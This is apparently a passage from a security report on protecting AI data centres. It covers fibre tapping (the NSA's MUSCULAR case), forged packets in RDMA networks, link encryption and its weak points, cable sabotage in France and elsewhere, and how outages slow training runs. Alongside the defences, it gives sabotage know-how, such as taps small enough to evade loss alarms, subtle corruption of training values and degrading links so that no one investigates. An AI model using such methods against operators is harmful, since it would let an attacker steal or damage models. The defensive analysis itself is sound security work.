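The agencies called the operation MUSCULAR. The Post's story drew on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and on interviews with officials. GCHQ fed everything from the cables into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA software then unpacked the formats that Google and Yahoo used inside their networks, and filters kept what the analysts wanted. According to one NSA document, there were 181,280,466 new records in 30 days. They included both metadata, such as the sender, recipient and time of an email, and content, such as text, sound and video.

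The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, disputed the report. According to PBS's *Snowden documents reveal that the NSA tapped Google and Yahoo data centers*, he said that the agency was "not authorized" to do this and had to go through a court. That is a claim about the law, and the Post had reported that the court had no jurisdiction over collection abroad. According to an interview on PBS, the agencies held data in formats found only on the companies' private systems, which is stronger evidence for the story. Where and how the agencies reached the cables remained unknown.

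In a report carried by the Taipei Times (2013), people familiar with the networks suspected Level 3, a carrier whose cables both companies used. Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA* took the carrier's refusal to discuss government requests as a hint that it had cooperated. This is thin evidence against Level 3, but a carrier can copy traffic at its own equipment, willingly or under a legal order, without anyone entering the customer's buildings.

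### Why the links were unencrypted

Google and Yahoo had guarded their buildings closely, with biometric checks and heat-sensitive cameras at Google's sites. They had also bought or leased thousands of miles of fibre for their exclusive use, and insiders told the Post that the companies had reason to think these networks were safe. EFF, a US digital-rights group, thought the companies had probably left the data unencrypted because they considered dedicated links secure. Although no other customer used the fibre, the cables ran through places the companies did not control.

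An NSA sketch of Google's network marks the point where the public internet met Google's own network, with a note that encryption was added and removed there. Google had encrypted all its users' email connections since 2010, so someone listening on a café's wifi could not read the messages. But copies of those messages travelled unencrypted between Google's data centres. Yahoo sometimes sent entire email archives, with years of messages and attachments, from one site to another. An AI company that keeps spare checkpoints at a second site sends something more valuable, because a checkpoint contains the whole model.

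Google had already planned in 2012 to encrypt the links, and it sped up the work in June 2013 after the first Snowden stories, according to The Japan Times' *Google races to keep out government spies* (2013). Soon after the MUSCULAR story, a Google engineer wrote that all the traffic shown in the NSA's slides was now encrypted, as Techdirt reported. *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* (Lidzborski, 2014) announced that Google encrypted every Gmail message as it moved between data centres.

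Yahoo had announced no such plan when the story appeared. In *Status Update*, its security chief, Stamos, wrote that traffic between its data centres was fully encrypted as of 31 March 2014. These are the companies' own statements, which outsiders could not easily check. Still, Yahoo needed only five months, which suggests that trust in private fibre had been a bigger obstacle to encryption than the technology.

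Guo and Tomlinson warn that a company training one model across several data centres is exposed in the same way, because attackers could intercept the traffic or place themselves between the sites. They give the example of Microsoft's network, which uses dedicated fibre, as Google's and Yahoo's did. Their draft calls for end-to-end encryption in general terms but proposes no specific protection for these cables.

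### How a tap takes light from a fibre

An optical fibre has a glass core inside a layer of slightly different glass. Light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core and follows the cable. Where the fibre bends tightly, some light meets the boundary too steeply and leaks out, and a detector can collect it. A splitter, a small component that sends a fixed share of the light down a second fibre, is a more reliable way to collect light. Installing one briefly interrupts the link, but many networks already contain splitters for monitoring.

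A tap that diverts a fraction *f* of the light causes a loss of −10 × log₁₀(1 − *f*) decibels. Diverting 1 per cent causes a loss of about 0.04 decibels, the same as about 220 metres of ordinary long-distance fibre. A single connector can lose several times that amount, and readings drift as temperatures change and lasers age. An alarm set at 0.04 decibels would sound constantly, but one set at 1 decibel would miss any tap that took less than about a fifth of the light.

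A spy who diverts one per cent of the light in a fibre may collect enough to read the traffic. An 80-kilometre fibre that loses 0.2 decibels a kilometre delivers only about 2.5 per cent of the original light to the far end. A one per cent tap close to the transmitter would therefore collect two-fifths as much light as the intended receiver gets, and an amplifier can make up much of the difference.

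Loss monitoring also detects only changes. If the tap was already there when the operator first measured the link, its loss is part of the normal reading.

The volume of traffic may be the spy's larger problem. One modern optical channel carrying 400 gigabits a second can produce about 4.3 petabytes a day, and a single fibre can hold dozens of channels. A 1-terabyte weight file would cross that channel in 20 seconds, so the spy would have to identify and save the right 20 seconds of traffic. On an unencrypted link, file names and storage addresses would help the spy find the file.

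### What altering traffic requires

A tap of this kind can only copy traffic, because the rest of the light carries the original message on to its destination. To alter traffic, an intruder has to install equipment in the path that receives each message, changes it and sends it on, or take over a switch or router already there. The Post's account of MUSCULAR describes only copying.

Inserting equipment breaks the link, usually for seconds or longer, and the operator's machines record the interruption. This is a much clearer warning than a loss of 0.04 decibels, provided somebody investigates it. An intruder can hide the interruption by inserting the equipment during a carrier's repair, when everyone expects the link to be down. Operators can check for this by measuring the fibre after every repair and asking the carrier to explain any change.

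An intruder can take over a router through its management connection, without breaking the cable. Guarding the fibre may therefore not protect its traffic if the management network is poorly secured.

### Why checksums do not stop forgery

Network equipment checks messages for damage. The sender attaches a short number, called a checksum, computed from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. Suppose the checksum were the total of the digits. A coolant setpoint of 25 would travel with the checksum 7. If electrical noise turned the 25 into 26, the receiver would get 8, notice the mismatch and discard the message. But an intruder who changed the setpoint to 45 could also change the checksum to 9, and the receiver would accept the message.

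Real networks use a better formula, the cyclic redundancy check. A 32-bit version misses only about one random error in 4.3 billion. Like the digit sum and the Modbus checksum, it fails against an intruder because the formula is public and involves no secret.

A message authentication code adds a secret key to the calculation. An intruder without the key can only guess the code, and a guess at a 128-bit code has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right. If the code also covers a message number that never repeats, the receiver can reject old messages that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

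Encryption alone does not always provide this protection. With some methods, changing one bit of the encrypted message changes the same bit of the decrypted one. An intruder who knows where a setpoint sits in the message could alter the setpoint without being able to read the message. Authenticated encryption, such as the widely used AES-GCM, keeps the message secret and also lets the receiver detect such changes.

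### Forged packets in the compute fabric

Most large compute fabrics use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one server's network card reads or writes a second server's memory without involving the second server's main processor. InfiniBand, a specialised network, uses RDMA, and RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) runs it on ordinary Ethernet equipment. RDMA is fast because it bypasses the operating system, but this also removes a chance to reject suspicious messages. Basic RDMA packets carry connection numbers, sequence numbers and memory keys unencrypted, protected only by checksums.

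In 2021 a research project called ReDMArk showed that attackers could inject forged packets into RDMA networks. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) cites it as evidence that such networks need encryption and describes two remedies. One is IPsec, a standard for encrypting network packets. The other, a research design called sRDMA, adds an authentication code to each packet and uses processors on the network card to check it.

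*NeVerMore* (2022) found a weakness that IPsec did not remove. In its attack, a user without administrator rights on the victim's machine forges packets for another program's connection. An operating system normally prevents this, but RDMA lets programs communicate with the network card directly. The packets also don't identify the sender's end of the connection, so the receiver cannot tell a forged packet from a genuine one.

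The researchers injected packets even into connections that IPsec protected, which ReDMArk's tool could not do. This probably worked because encryption between two machines covers everything one sends to the other, including packets forged on the sending machine. Encryption therefore stops an intruder on the cable but may not stop a malicious user or AI agent on the server. Giving each customer or job its own machine reduces that risk.

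By 2026 operators could buy encryption for several kinds of fabric, though they often had to turn it on. Some NVIDIA network cards can encrypt RoCE traffic with IPsec in hardware. Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI fabrics, included optional encryption and authentication in its first specification, published in June 2025. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can protect NVLink, the short connections between chips in a server or rack, in confidential-computing mode. The InfiniBand standard does not encrypt data, and it relies on access keys that are sent unencrypted, so its users need other software or hardware to protect their traffic.

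### From an altered message to a damaged model

The simplest ways to harm a model by altering messages do not involve the compute fabric. An intruder could change a management command to alter a training job's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is slightly too high could waste weeks of work before anyone identifies the cause. Staff can catch the change early if a second system compares each job's actual settings with an approved copy.

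On the storage network, an intruder could change training examples or a checkpoint on the way to disk. Guo and Tomlinson warn that poisoned data can skew training and make a model unreliable. A fairly cheap defence is for the program that creates a file to compute a cryptographic fingerprint of it and store the fingerprint elsewhere. Any program that later reads the file can recompute the fingerprint and compare the two. This detects changes made after the first calculation, unless the intruder can replace both the file and its fingerprint.

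Usefully altering the training traffic itself is harder. Many AI chips store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16. Changing one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably wreck the calculation at once and force staff to return to the last checkpoint. If the least significant bit is changed instead, 0.5 becomes about 0.504, a difference that training would probably absorb. A saboteur who wanted a lasting, hidden fault would need to make changes between these extremes, in the right packets and perhaps over many steps. Training software also averages results from many chips, which dilutes a small change to any one chip's results.

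Researchers have demonstrated some of the steps separately. *ReDMArk* and *NeVerMore* describe attacks in which RDMA connections accepted forged packets. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers disturbed an AI chip's memory and made models substantially less accurate. No one has publicly combined such steps to alter packets in a large training run and give the finished model a chosen fault. There is also no public case of an intruder using a tapped cable to change a company's training data or checkpoints.

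An attack meant only to waste time requires less precision. Staff might mistake it for silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error, just as they might blame faulty hardware for slow sabotage through a BMC. Guo and Tomlinson list software checks and repeated calculations as defences against faulty chips, and these might also expose altered traffic.

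### What link encryption hides, and where it stops

MACsec, a standard for Ethernet, encrypts each packet between two neighbouring devices and attaches an authentication code. It also numbers the packets so that the receiver can reject replays. MACsec adds at most about 32 bytes to each packet, or 0.8 per cent for a packet of 4,096 bytes. Encryption in the optical transport layer works lower down, in the equipment that turns data into light, and covers everything on an optical channel. Some optical products encrypt data without authenticating it, so buyers need to check that a product does both.

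| Protection | What a tap can still observe | Where the data become readable | Who usually holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transport encryption | That the channel is running | Optical terminals at each end | The operator of the terminals, often a carrier |
| MACsec | Ethernet addresses, packet sizes and timing | The switch or router at each end of the hop | The operator of those devices |
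| IPsec | Outer network addresses, packet sizes and timing | Gateways or servers at each end | The operator of the gateways or servers |
| Encryption by the application | Network addresses, packet sizes and timing | The programs at each end | The team that runs the programs |

Optical encryption can hide traffic patterns as well as content, because the channel sends at a constant rate. The other methods leave the patterns visible unless the operator adds padding.

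Suppose a checkpoint crosses three cables joined by two switches, with MACsec on every cable. A tap on any cable yields only encrypted data, but an intruder who controls either switch can read and alter the checkpoint, because the switch decrypts each packet before encrypting it again for the next cable. The NSA's sketch marked the same kind of weak point at the edge of Google's network. If the storage program encrypts and authenticates the checkpoint before sending it, the switches handle only protected data. Using both methods takes more computing, but MACsec hides the addresses and file requests that the storage program's encryption may leave exposed.

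Who holds the encryption keys matters as much as which encryption method is used. If a carrier supplies the encryption and holds the keys, its staff, or a government that can compel them, may be able to read the traffic. An operator can avoid this by encrypting the data before it reaches the carrier. The main risk then comes from the operator's own administrators, and a stolen switch password may be more useful to a spy than a tap on the fibre.

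MACsec has another weakness when operators use a fixed shared key, as many do. The devices use that long-term key to deliver the temporary keys that encrypt the traffic. A spy who records both the traffic and the key exchange, then later obtains the long-term key, can decrypt the whole recording. Changing the long-term key regularly and destroying old copies limits how much one theft exposes. Where the equipment supports it, a key exchange with forward secrecy is better, because a spy who later steals the long-term key can't use it to decrypt old recordings.

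Some switches can be set to continue without encryption if the two ends fail to agree on a key. An intruder who prevents them from agreeing could then turn off the encryption, much as a device attached to a badge reader's cable could do with some OSDP controllers. A fail-closed setting stops the traffic instead, but an expired key can then halt a training run, so the operator needs to test key changes before relying on them.

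### Guarded cables and fibre that detects touch

Before encryption was fast and cheap enough for every link, governments protected many cables physically, and they still do. The US rule CNSSI 7003, from the Committee on National Security Systems, covers protected distribution systems (PDSs), which carry unencrypted classified information through less secure areas. Because a determined intruder might still reach the cable, a PDS has to make access difficult and ensure that any access leaves signs.

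In a hardened protected distribution system (PDS), the cable runs through strong conduit, typically metal, with permanently sealed joints and locked access boxes. Inspectors check the route for cuts, fresh paint or disturbed seals, at intervals that depend on the surroundings and the sensitivity of the traffic. An intruder who tampers with the conduit just after an inspection can go undetected until the next one. An alarmed carrier shortens that time with sensors, often optical fibres inside the conduit, that detect movement or vibration. It relies on the same guards and alarm lines as the door alarms.

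Fibre sensing can extend this monitoring beyond a building. An optical time-domain reflectometer sends pulses of light down a fibre and times the reflections, which shows where light is being lost. Engineers can compare the loss at each splice with an earlier reading, which makes a small new loss easier to find than measuring the whole link would. A tap that takes very little light may still go undetected.

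Distributed acoustic sensing detects vibration from small changes in the light reflected within a fibre. It can locate digging or a disturbed manhole to within several metres along tens of kilometres of cable. Trains, cars and roadworks also cause vibration, so the operator has to learn what is normal for each stretch. Guards may not reach a remote manhole in time, but the operator can still move sensitive traffic to another route and have the cable inspected before using it again.

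### When encryption can replace conduit

If the operator controls the keys and both ends are secure, authenticated encryption usually keeps traffic between two sites secret without a PDS. Building hardened conduit for 50 kilometres along public roads would cost a great deal and add little secrecy. US rules likewise treat a PDS as an alternative to approved encryption.

Conduit is easier to justify for the short cable between a server and a separate encryption device, because that cable carries unencrypted data. The same applies to fabric cables if the operator has left encryption off for speed. These cables may run inside a guarded hall, but a contractor or neighbouring tenant could have a reason to be there. The draft SL5 standard has a separate rule on conduit for such cases.

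Conduit and sensing also address some problems that encryption does not. They make cables harder to cut, and they can reveal someone attaching equipment to delay time signals. Many door contacts, card readers and older pump controllers cannot encrypt. Replacing them may take years, so an operator might start with sealed conduit on the few wires where a false signal could open a cable room or stop a chiller.

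## Cut and degraded fibre: attacks in France and the effect on training runs

Encryption and sealed conduit protect the data a cable carries, but an attacker can still stop the traffic by cutting the cable anywhere along its route. In France, unknown people cut several long-distance cables in one night in April 2022, and did so again in July 2024. Nobody has shown that they were targeting data centres, but AI companies rent fibre in the same kinds of cable. The two attacks had very different results.

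### April 2022: three directions in two hours

Early on 27 April 2022, three outages began at 03:20, 03:40 and 05:20, according to The Connexion's *Tens of thousands of French homes lose internet as vandals cut cables* (2022). Someone had cut cables on the routes from Paris to Lyon, Strasbourg and Lille. Le Parisien located the damage at Fresnes-en-Woëvre in eastern France and at Souppes-sur-Loing and Le Coudray-Montceaux, south of Paris. Data Center Dynamics' *Perpetrators, reasoning for April attack on Paris fiber cables still a mystery* describes cuts to the north, south and east of the capital, but none of Le Parisien's three places is to the north, so its list may be incomplete.

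The attack hit about ten companies. DE-CIX, which runs exchanges where networks pass traffic to one another, lost dark fibre (cable rented without equipment, to which the customer connects its own). Zayo, another network company, had cables cut in two places. The internet provider Free suffered most. About 1 per cent of its subscribers were affected, according to InCyber's *How can we protect ourselves against network infrastructure sabotage*, while The Connexion reported around 100,000 customers affected.

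Service had largely returned by midday because operators had moved traffic to other routes, though crews may not yet have repaired the cables. Sami Slim of the data-centre company Telehouse compared the rerouting to closing a motorway and sending the cars along ordinary main roads. In some places the attackers had removed sections of cable. CyberScoop's *How the French fiber optic cable attacks accentuate critical infrastructure vulnerabilities* quotes an operator as saying that the attackers had cut cables on both sides to complicate repairs, leaving tens of thousands of fibres to rejoin.

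The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation into damage to the nation's fundamental interests, according to AP's *French investigate who is behind fiber optic cables sabotage* (2022). France's domestic intelligence agency and the judicial police took on the case (Insurance Journal, 2022). Data Center Dynamics reported later that year that nobody had claimed responsibility and police had announced no arrests.

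Telecoms executives called the attack the work of professionals. They had an interest in saying so because their federation wanted harsher penalties, but an intelligence source quoted in The Connexion's *Mass attack on internet cables in France 'almost professional'* also pointed out that few people know where the access hatches are. Such attacks don't always need a team. Orange attributed two sets of cuts near Paris in 2020 to one person, and one set disconnected more than 100,000 customers. In 2022, however, two outages began only twenty minutes apart in distant places, which suggests at least two groups.

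### July 2024: more places, less disruption

The second attack came on the night of 28–29 July 2024, during the Paris Olympics and three days after arsonists disrupted the high-speed railways. SFR, a large operator, recorded incidents between 1 and 3 am in six departments, and Free reported trouble in two more, according to Euronews' *Multiple fibre optic networks vandalised across France* (2024). *France suspects leftists in rail attacks as telecoms networks hit*, by Stargardter and Thomas, lists five sites. A notice from the Parquet de Paris (2024), the city's public prosecutor, lists damage at four locations, from the Oise in the north to the Mediterranean coast near Marseille.

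The telecoms regulator, Arcep, put the number of people affected at 11,000. Tom's Hardware's *Overnight fiber optic sabotage disrupts telecommunications in several French regions* reports that SFR's long-distance network consists of large loops that reroute traffic automatically after a cut, though about 10,000 of its fixed-line customers still had problems. The Internet Society's *Attempted Internet Sabotage in France Shows the Importance of Internet Resilience* reports that services that measure internet traffic showed almost no drop nationwide.

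Investigators treated the cuts as a possible crime against the nation's fundamental interests, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The prosecutor assigned the case to the anti-terrorist branch of the judicial police and to the gendarmerie. The notice does not name a suspect. Romain Bonenfant, who runs the telecoms federation, told Reuters that the attackers either worked for the industry or "had information". The Paris police chief declined to say whether the rail and cable attacks were connected.

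The location of the cuts probably did more than the internet's design to keep the effect of the 2024 attacks mild. The Internet Society credits the design, because packets can take any open route through France's nearly two thousand networks, whereas a high-speed train needs a particular track. But France had the same kind of internet in 2022, when tens of thousands of people lost service. A loop survives one cut because traffic can go round the other way, but two cuts isolate everything between them. In 2022 the attackers hit three main routes out of Paris almost together. The 2024 cuts were spread across the country, so most loops may have lost only one side.

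### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

On 15 June 2025 somebody cut 13 cables near Van Nuys, a suburb of Los Angeles. The cables contained more than 2,600 fibres (The Desk, 2025). Charter, which owns them, said that over 50,000 homes and 500 businesses lost service, including a US military base, according to Fierce Network's *Operators are sick and tired of the fiber cut security risk*. The Los Angeles police investigated the cuts as vandalism and said their own emergency communications had kept working.

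In July 2026 someone cut another Charter cable, in nearby Santa Clarita. Crews repaired its 700-odd fibres the same day, according to CBS News' *Spectrum restores service in Santa Clarita after "criminal attack"*. Charter counted 18,327 attacks across the US telecommunications industry in 2025, up 59 per cent in a year. That total probably includes many copper thefts, so it is weak evidence about deliberate attacks on fibre.

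On a Saturday afternoon in August 2026, attackers in the German town of Backnang opened a concrete shaft beside the railway and cut several cables, disrupting trains as well as internet and telephone services, according to ZDFheute's *Bahn-Kabel durchtrennt*. The rail operator noticed on Sunday, when its signals wrongly showed a train on the track. Repairs took about three and a half hours that night.

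None of these attackers is known to have chosen a cable because it served a data centre. States are preparing more selective attacks. In spring 2026 British, Norwegian and US forces interrupted a Russian exercise near Svalbard, according to The Insider's *NATO allies disrupt Russian preparations to disable Arctic undersea cables near Svalbard*, which relays a Reuters report. Western officials said the Russian vessels were practising disabling undersea cables without revealing who had done it. The vessels damaged no cables, and Russia denies preparing for a conflict with NATO.

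### Why training waits for its slowest link

A cut long-distance cable would affect a training run that spans several sites, because the chips have to exchange results over that cable as they do over the compute fabric. It would not necessarily stop a run inside one building.

In synchronous training, each chip uses its own share of the examples to calculate how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results and all apply the same update. No chip can begin the next step until the combined result arrives, so the slowest exchange limits the speed of all of them.

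Suppose a training step lasts one second, including 0.3 seconds for the data exchange. If one essential link falls to half speed and the traffic has no other route, the exchange takes 0.6 seconds and the step takes 1.3 seconds. Every chip in the cluster then does 23 per cent less work per hour.

This problem gets worse as the number of links grows. If each of 10,000 links has a 1-in-10,000 chance of running slowly during a given step, about 63 per cent of steps will have at least one slow link.

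The time a network takes to recover from a fibre failure also affects training. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes a simulated cluster of 256,000 nodes in which a server's link failed and packets sent over it were lost until the network adjusted. Near-worst-case exchanges took 53 per cent longer when the adjustment took 100 milliseconds, and 260 per cent longer when it took 300 milliseconds. NVIDIA has an interest in this comparison because it sells equipment that recovers faster, and nobody has tested the result on a real cluster of that size. The mechanism is plausible, though, because hundreds of thousands of chips may be waiting for the same missing packets.

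### How often links fail without an attacker

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training run on 16,384 chips had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Switches and network cables caused 35 of the unexpected interruptions (8.4 per cent), and network cards caused another seven. The AI chips and their memory caused about half.

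Other operators report similar or larger shares. According to *SHIFT* (2025), Alibaba traced 9.1 per cent of its training failures to network cards and 6.7 per cent to optical parts, a network total of 15.8 per cent. Microsoft Azure attributed 8.3 per cent of failures in its InfiniBand clusters to the network.

Two recent papers say that a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every half hour, but they reach that figure differently. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate based on current failure rates for AI chips. Scaling up Meta's record gives the same result. *MCCL* (2026) considers only the links between network cards and switches, and assumes that each lasts five years on average. With 100,000 such links, the first failure would come in about 26 minutes.

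The assumed five-year life looks pessimistic for outright failures. In production, 0.057 per cent of Alibaba's links of this kind failed each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, 100,000 links would have about 57 failures a month, or one every 13 hours. Alibaba's figure probably excludes flaps, in which a link drops and comes back by itself.

Flaps are far more common. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) covers the networks on which OpenAI trained its newest models at the time, and describes the flaps in one cluster as constant. Very few network faults stopped a job or slowed it much, because each network card spread its traffic over four ports and could continue on the others if one failed. During one run on 75,000 chips, staff had to restart core switches four times. The newest large networks can therefore withstand many faults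 that would have ended a run a few years ago, at least if an attacker doesn't damage several paths at once.

### How much time a stoppage costs

When a fault does stop a run, the chips return to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time. In 1974 the computer scientist John W. Young worked out the best compromise:

interval between saves = √(2 × save time × mean time between failures)

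If a save takes one minute and failures come three hours apart, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving then takes one minute in 19, or 5.3 per cent of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so 9.5 minutes in every 180, or another 5.3 per cent, are lost. A ten-minute restart adds 5.6 per cent.

| Mean time between failures | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work | Time lost with a 10-minute restart |
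|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10.5% | About 16% |
| 90 minutes | 13 minutes | 14.9% | About 26% |
| 30 minutes | 8 minutes | About 26% | About 59% |

The last row is approximate, because Young's formula assumes that the time between failures is much longer than the time needed to save and restart. Still, a cluster that stopped every half hour would get little done.

A saboteur with no access to the model could move an operator from the first row to the second by causing one extra stoppage every three hours. A run planned for 60 days would then take about 68.

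Faster recovery is a good defence against both accidents and sabotage. When failures come 30 minutes apart, a five-second save and a one-minute restart cut the loss from about 59 per cent to about 11 per cent. Meta kept its chips training more than 90 per cent of the time despite a failure every three hours, so its loss must have been below the 16 per cent in the table. Not every operator can save so quickly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites checkpoints to remote storage that took 30 to 40 minutes every three hours.

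### Faults that come and go

A severed cable triggers an alarm and leaves two cut ends. In Backnang, police soon considered a digger accident unlikely because they had found tool marks and a suspicious pattern of damage, and the railway had no building work there, according to MOPO's *Kabel an Bahnstrecke zerschnitten*.

An intermittent fault leaves much less evidence. The link may be working again by the time an engineer looks. Failing lasers, dirty connectors and software errors can also cause the same symptoms as tampering. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) lists flapping among the faults its team regularly encountered. Finding the bad network card was tedious and required separate communication tests.

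Hidden slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to figures cited in *MCCL*, and hardware faults can last much longer. The half-speed link described above would waste about 17 minutes of cluster time over 72 minutes. A clean failure would waste about 20 minutes, including the restart, under the conditions in the table's first row. A saboteur can therefore do almost as much damage by slowing a link as by disabling it, and staff may never investigate the slowdown.

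Added delay is even harder to judge, because carriers often change routes for ordinary maintenance and a customer may not be able to tell this from an attacker's equipment in the path. Light travels through fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a 500-kilometre detour adds 2.5 milliseconds each way. A chatbot user would not notice, but a training run that needs 40 sequential exchanges between sites per step would lose a tenth of a second on each step.

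Operators can distinguish some sabotage from wear by keeping a history of each link. A laser that weakens over several months is probably ageing. If the signal drops suddenly a few minutes after somebody opens the rack, operators need to find out why the rack was opened. Engineers should compare the times of faults with door records, work orders and job schedules, and check whether the failed parts came from one batch. They also need records from both ends of the link. OpenAI's network cards and switches recorded slightly different times for the same link outages, and such differences would be impossible to interpret if the clocks were not synchronised.

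An unusual number of link failures can also be a sign of sabotage. At Alibaba's failure rate, a hall with 1,000 links should have about 0.6 failures a month, and five in one month would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 months. Five failures in a month are therefore reason to inspect the hall and keep the removed parts. They don't prove sabotage, because a company with 100 halls would see such a month by chance every two or three years, and a defective batch could also be the cause.

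### What each kind of work loses

The same broken link can stop one activity at once and leave another running for days.

| Activity | After a complete cut | With a slow or intermittent link | What lets it continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in one building | Continues if only outside cables fail | Slows if the fault is in the compute fabric | Local checkpoints and training data |
| Training across sites | Stops, or continues with fewer chips | All sites wait for the slow link | Separate cable routes, less frequent exchanges |
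| Inference | Users cannot reach the site | Late or failed replies | Other sites with copies of the model and spare chips |
| Remote administration | Staff cannot see or change the servers | Logins and commands fail unpredictably | A separate connection, or engineers on site |
| Cooling and power without staff on site | Local controllers continue, but alarms don't get out | Gaps in readings, repeated false alarms | Local interlocks and someone close enough to respond |

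Inference is the easiest workload to move to other sites, provided they have spare capacity. If three equal sites each run at 60 per cent of capacity and one loses its connection, the other two can take over its work by running at 90 per cent. If all three start at 70 per cent, the other two would need to run at 105 per cent. Some services also depend on data held elsewhere. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI systems that fetch company documents or query live databases before answering, so a model that users can still reach may give worse answers if its link to that data fails.

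Losing remote administration usually causes little trouble in the first hour after a cut, because running jobs don't need a person watching. The loss matters most if something else breaks. An engineer may then be unable to restart a server or change a cooling setpoint remotely, because both the main network and the out-of-band management network reach the outside through the same cut cable.

A lost link to an unattended plant is harmless until a pump fails. The attackers in France in 2024 cut cables in the middle of the night, when a small site might have nobody in the building. A remote control room should therefore treat a lost link as an alarm and send somebody to the plant, even if the last readings were normal.

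### Separate routes and spare capacity

Running two cables along different routes is the obvious defence, but it is much less effective if the routes share a point of failure. If each route is out of service 1 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both will be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If both cross the same bridge, and problems there interrupt them for 0.1 per cent of the time, those problems alone will take both down for nearly nine hours a year.

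Circuits bought from two carriers may follow the same route, because carriers rent fibre in each other's cables. In 2022, cuts at only a few places affected about ten companies. An operator should ask for maps of the actual ducts, including the last few hundred metres into the building. The contract should also forbid a carrier from moving one circuit onto the other's route without notice. The operator should protect the maps, since telecoms executives said after both French attacks that the culprits knew the network or had information about it.

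Even separate routes do not fail independently when somebody attacks them, so the 53-minute figure does not apply to a group that cuts both on the same night. More useful measures for this threat are how many widely separated places an attacker would have to reach and how quickly the operator would notice the first cut. Svalbard's two cables follow parallel routes, which protects against a stray anchor, but a vessel equipped to disable one could probably reach the other.

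A second route also needs enough spare capacity to carry the first route's traffic. Suppose a company has two cables that can each carry 10 terabits a second, and it normally sends 7 over each. If one is cut, the company has 14 terabits a second to send and room for only 10. Free's customers had slower service in 2024 for a similar reason. The company can decide in advance to send alarms and administration traffic first, users' requests next and training traffic last, which would protect the site but might still halt the training run.

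Inside a hall, operators can connect each server to two switches. This removed a common cause of single-server failures at Alibaba, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. OpenAI's four-port cards go further, keeping three-quarters of their capacity if one port fails. These extra connections protect well against random faults but less well against an intruder with access to the switches' management network, who might disable them all.

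### Local control and repair

A site that may lose its outside connection needs to be able to run without it. Its cooling and power controllers should store their own operating limits, and its engineers need a way to log in when they can't reach the company's central password server. Emergency accounts let them do this but also attract intruders, so staff should keep the passwords sealed, record each use and change the password afterwards.

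Many operators would use a mobile connection as a backup for administration. According to Euronews, the 2024 cuts affected mobile services as well as fixed lines, because mobile masts also depend on fibre. A satellite connection is less dependent on fibre. It is too slow for training, but it can carry alarms and a few commands.

A second control room is another kind of backup. When the Santa Clarita cut interrupted emergency calls, the sheriff's office moved dispatching to a station about 26 miles away. An AI company could likewise move its network staff to a second room, as long as that room doesn't use the same cables.

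Repair time depends heavily on the number of fibres. At five minutes per joint, one technician would need about 217 hours to reconnect the 2,600 fibres in Van Nuys. Replacing a section of each cable would double this, because every fibre would need a joint at both ends. Ten technicians could then finish in a little under two days of continuous work. These figures are illustrative, and crews can join several fibres at once in some cables. Even so, the order of repair matters, because a customer whose contract doesn't give it priority may wait until the end.

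The company that owns the cable normally repairs it, so storing spare fibre is not enough for an AI operator. The operator can pay that company to keep suitable cable and trained crews nearby, and can stock optical parts for its own equipment. It should keep some replacement parts at another location in case an attacker also reaches the storeroom.

Repairing undersea cables requires specialised ships, which are harder to keep in reserve. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) begins with the Arctic exercise and asks who would do these repairs during a war. An AI company probably can't solve this problem by itself, but it can keep enough computing power, data and copies of its models on each side of an ocean to continue without the cable.

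### When encryption stops the traffic

Fail-closed encryption protects against eavesdropping, but it can stop traffic on a link even when the fibre is undamaged. This can happen because a key has expired, a clock is wrong, or an attacker repeatedly interferes with the messages that the encryption devices use to set up their keys.

Encryption can also prolong a brief fault. If a link drops for 50 milliseconds and the devices then take three seconds to establish new keys, traffic stops for just over three seconds. In NVIDIA's simulation, a recovery time of only 300 milliseconds slowed exchanges severely. A fabric whose links flap constantly therefore needs devices that keep their keys through a short interruption, or other paths with keys already in place.

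Letting data continue unencrypted would avoid these stoppages but give a spy a reason to cause failures. For model weights and checkpoints, stopping is clearly better, because a halt usually delays training by hours, while a leak is permanent.

Facility controls need a different arrangement, because the main danger there is a forged command. When authentication fails, the operator can block remote commands while the local controller keeps cooling the racks. Readings could still go out over a one-way connection, marked as unverified so that staff don't rely on them.

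Encrypting data twice eases the conflict. If the storage program has already encrypted a checkpoint, a failure of the link encryption exposes addresses and traffic patterns but not the weights. The operator might accept that exposure for an hour on a guarded cable. It shouldn't extend the exception to all traffic on the link, because old management software may still send passwords unencrypted.

Another solution is a second pair of encryption devices on a separate route, with different keys and its own power supply. If one pair stops, traffic moves to the other and never travels unencrypted. This costs more and doubles the number of devices that staff must update and guard. The draft SL5 standard also addresses redundant encryptors. The two pairs should not come from the same maker and run the same software, because a single flaw could then stop both. Their keys should also expire on different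 days.

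## Which links the SL5 draft standard protects and RAND's design removes

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what an AI company should build to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It requires encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between protected sites. It gives strong protection to any link that could carry model weights out of a site, but much less to links that an attacker could use only to stop the site from working, such as the line to a coolant pump. RAND has designed a data centre that avoids many of these links by keeping its connections to a minimum and making some of them one-way.

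### What the SL5 draft is for

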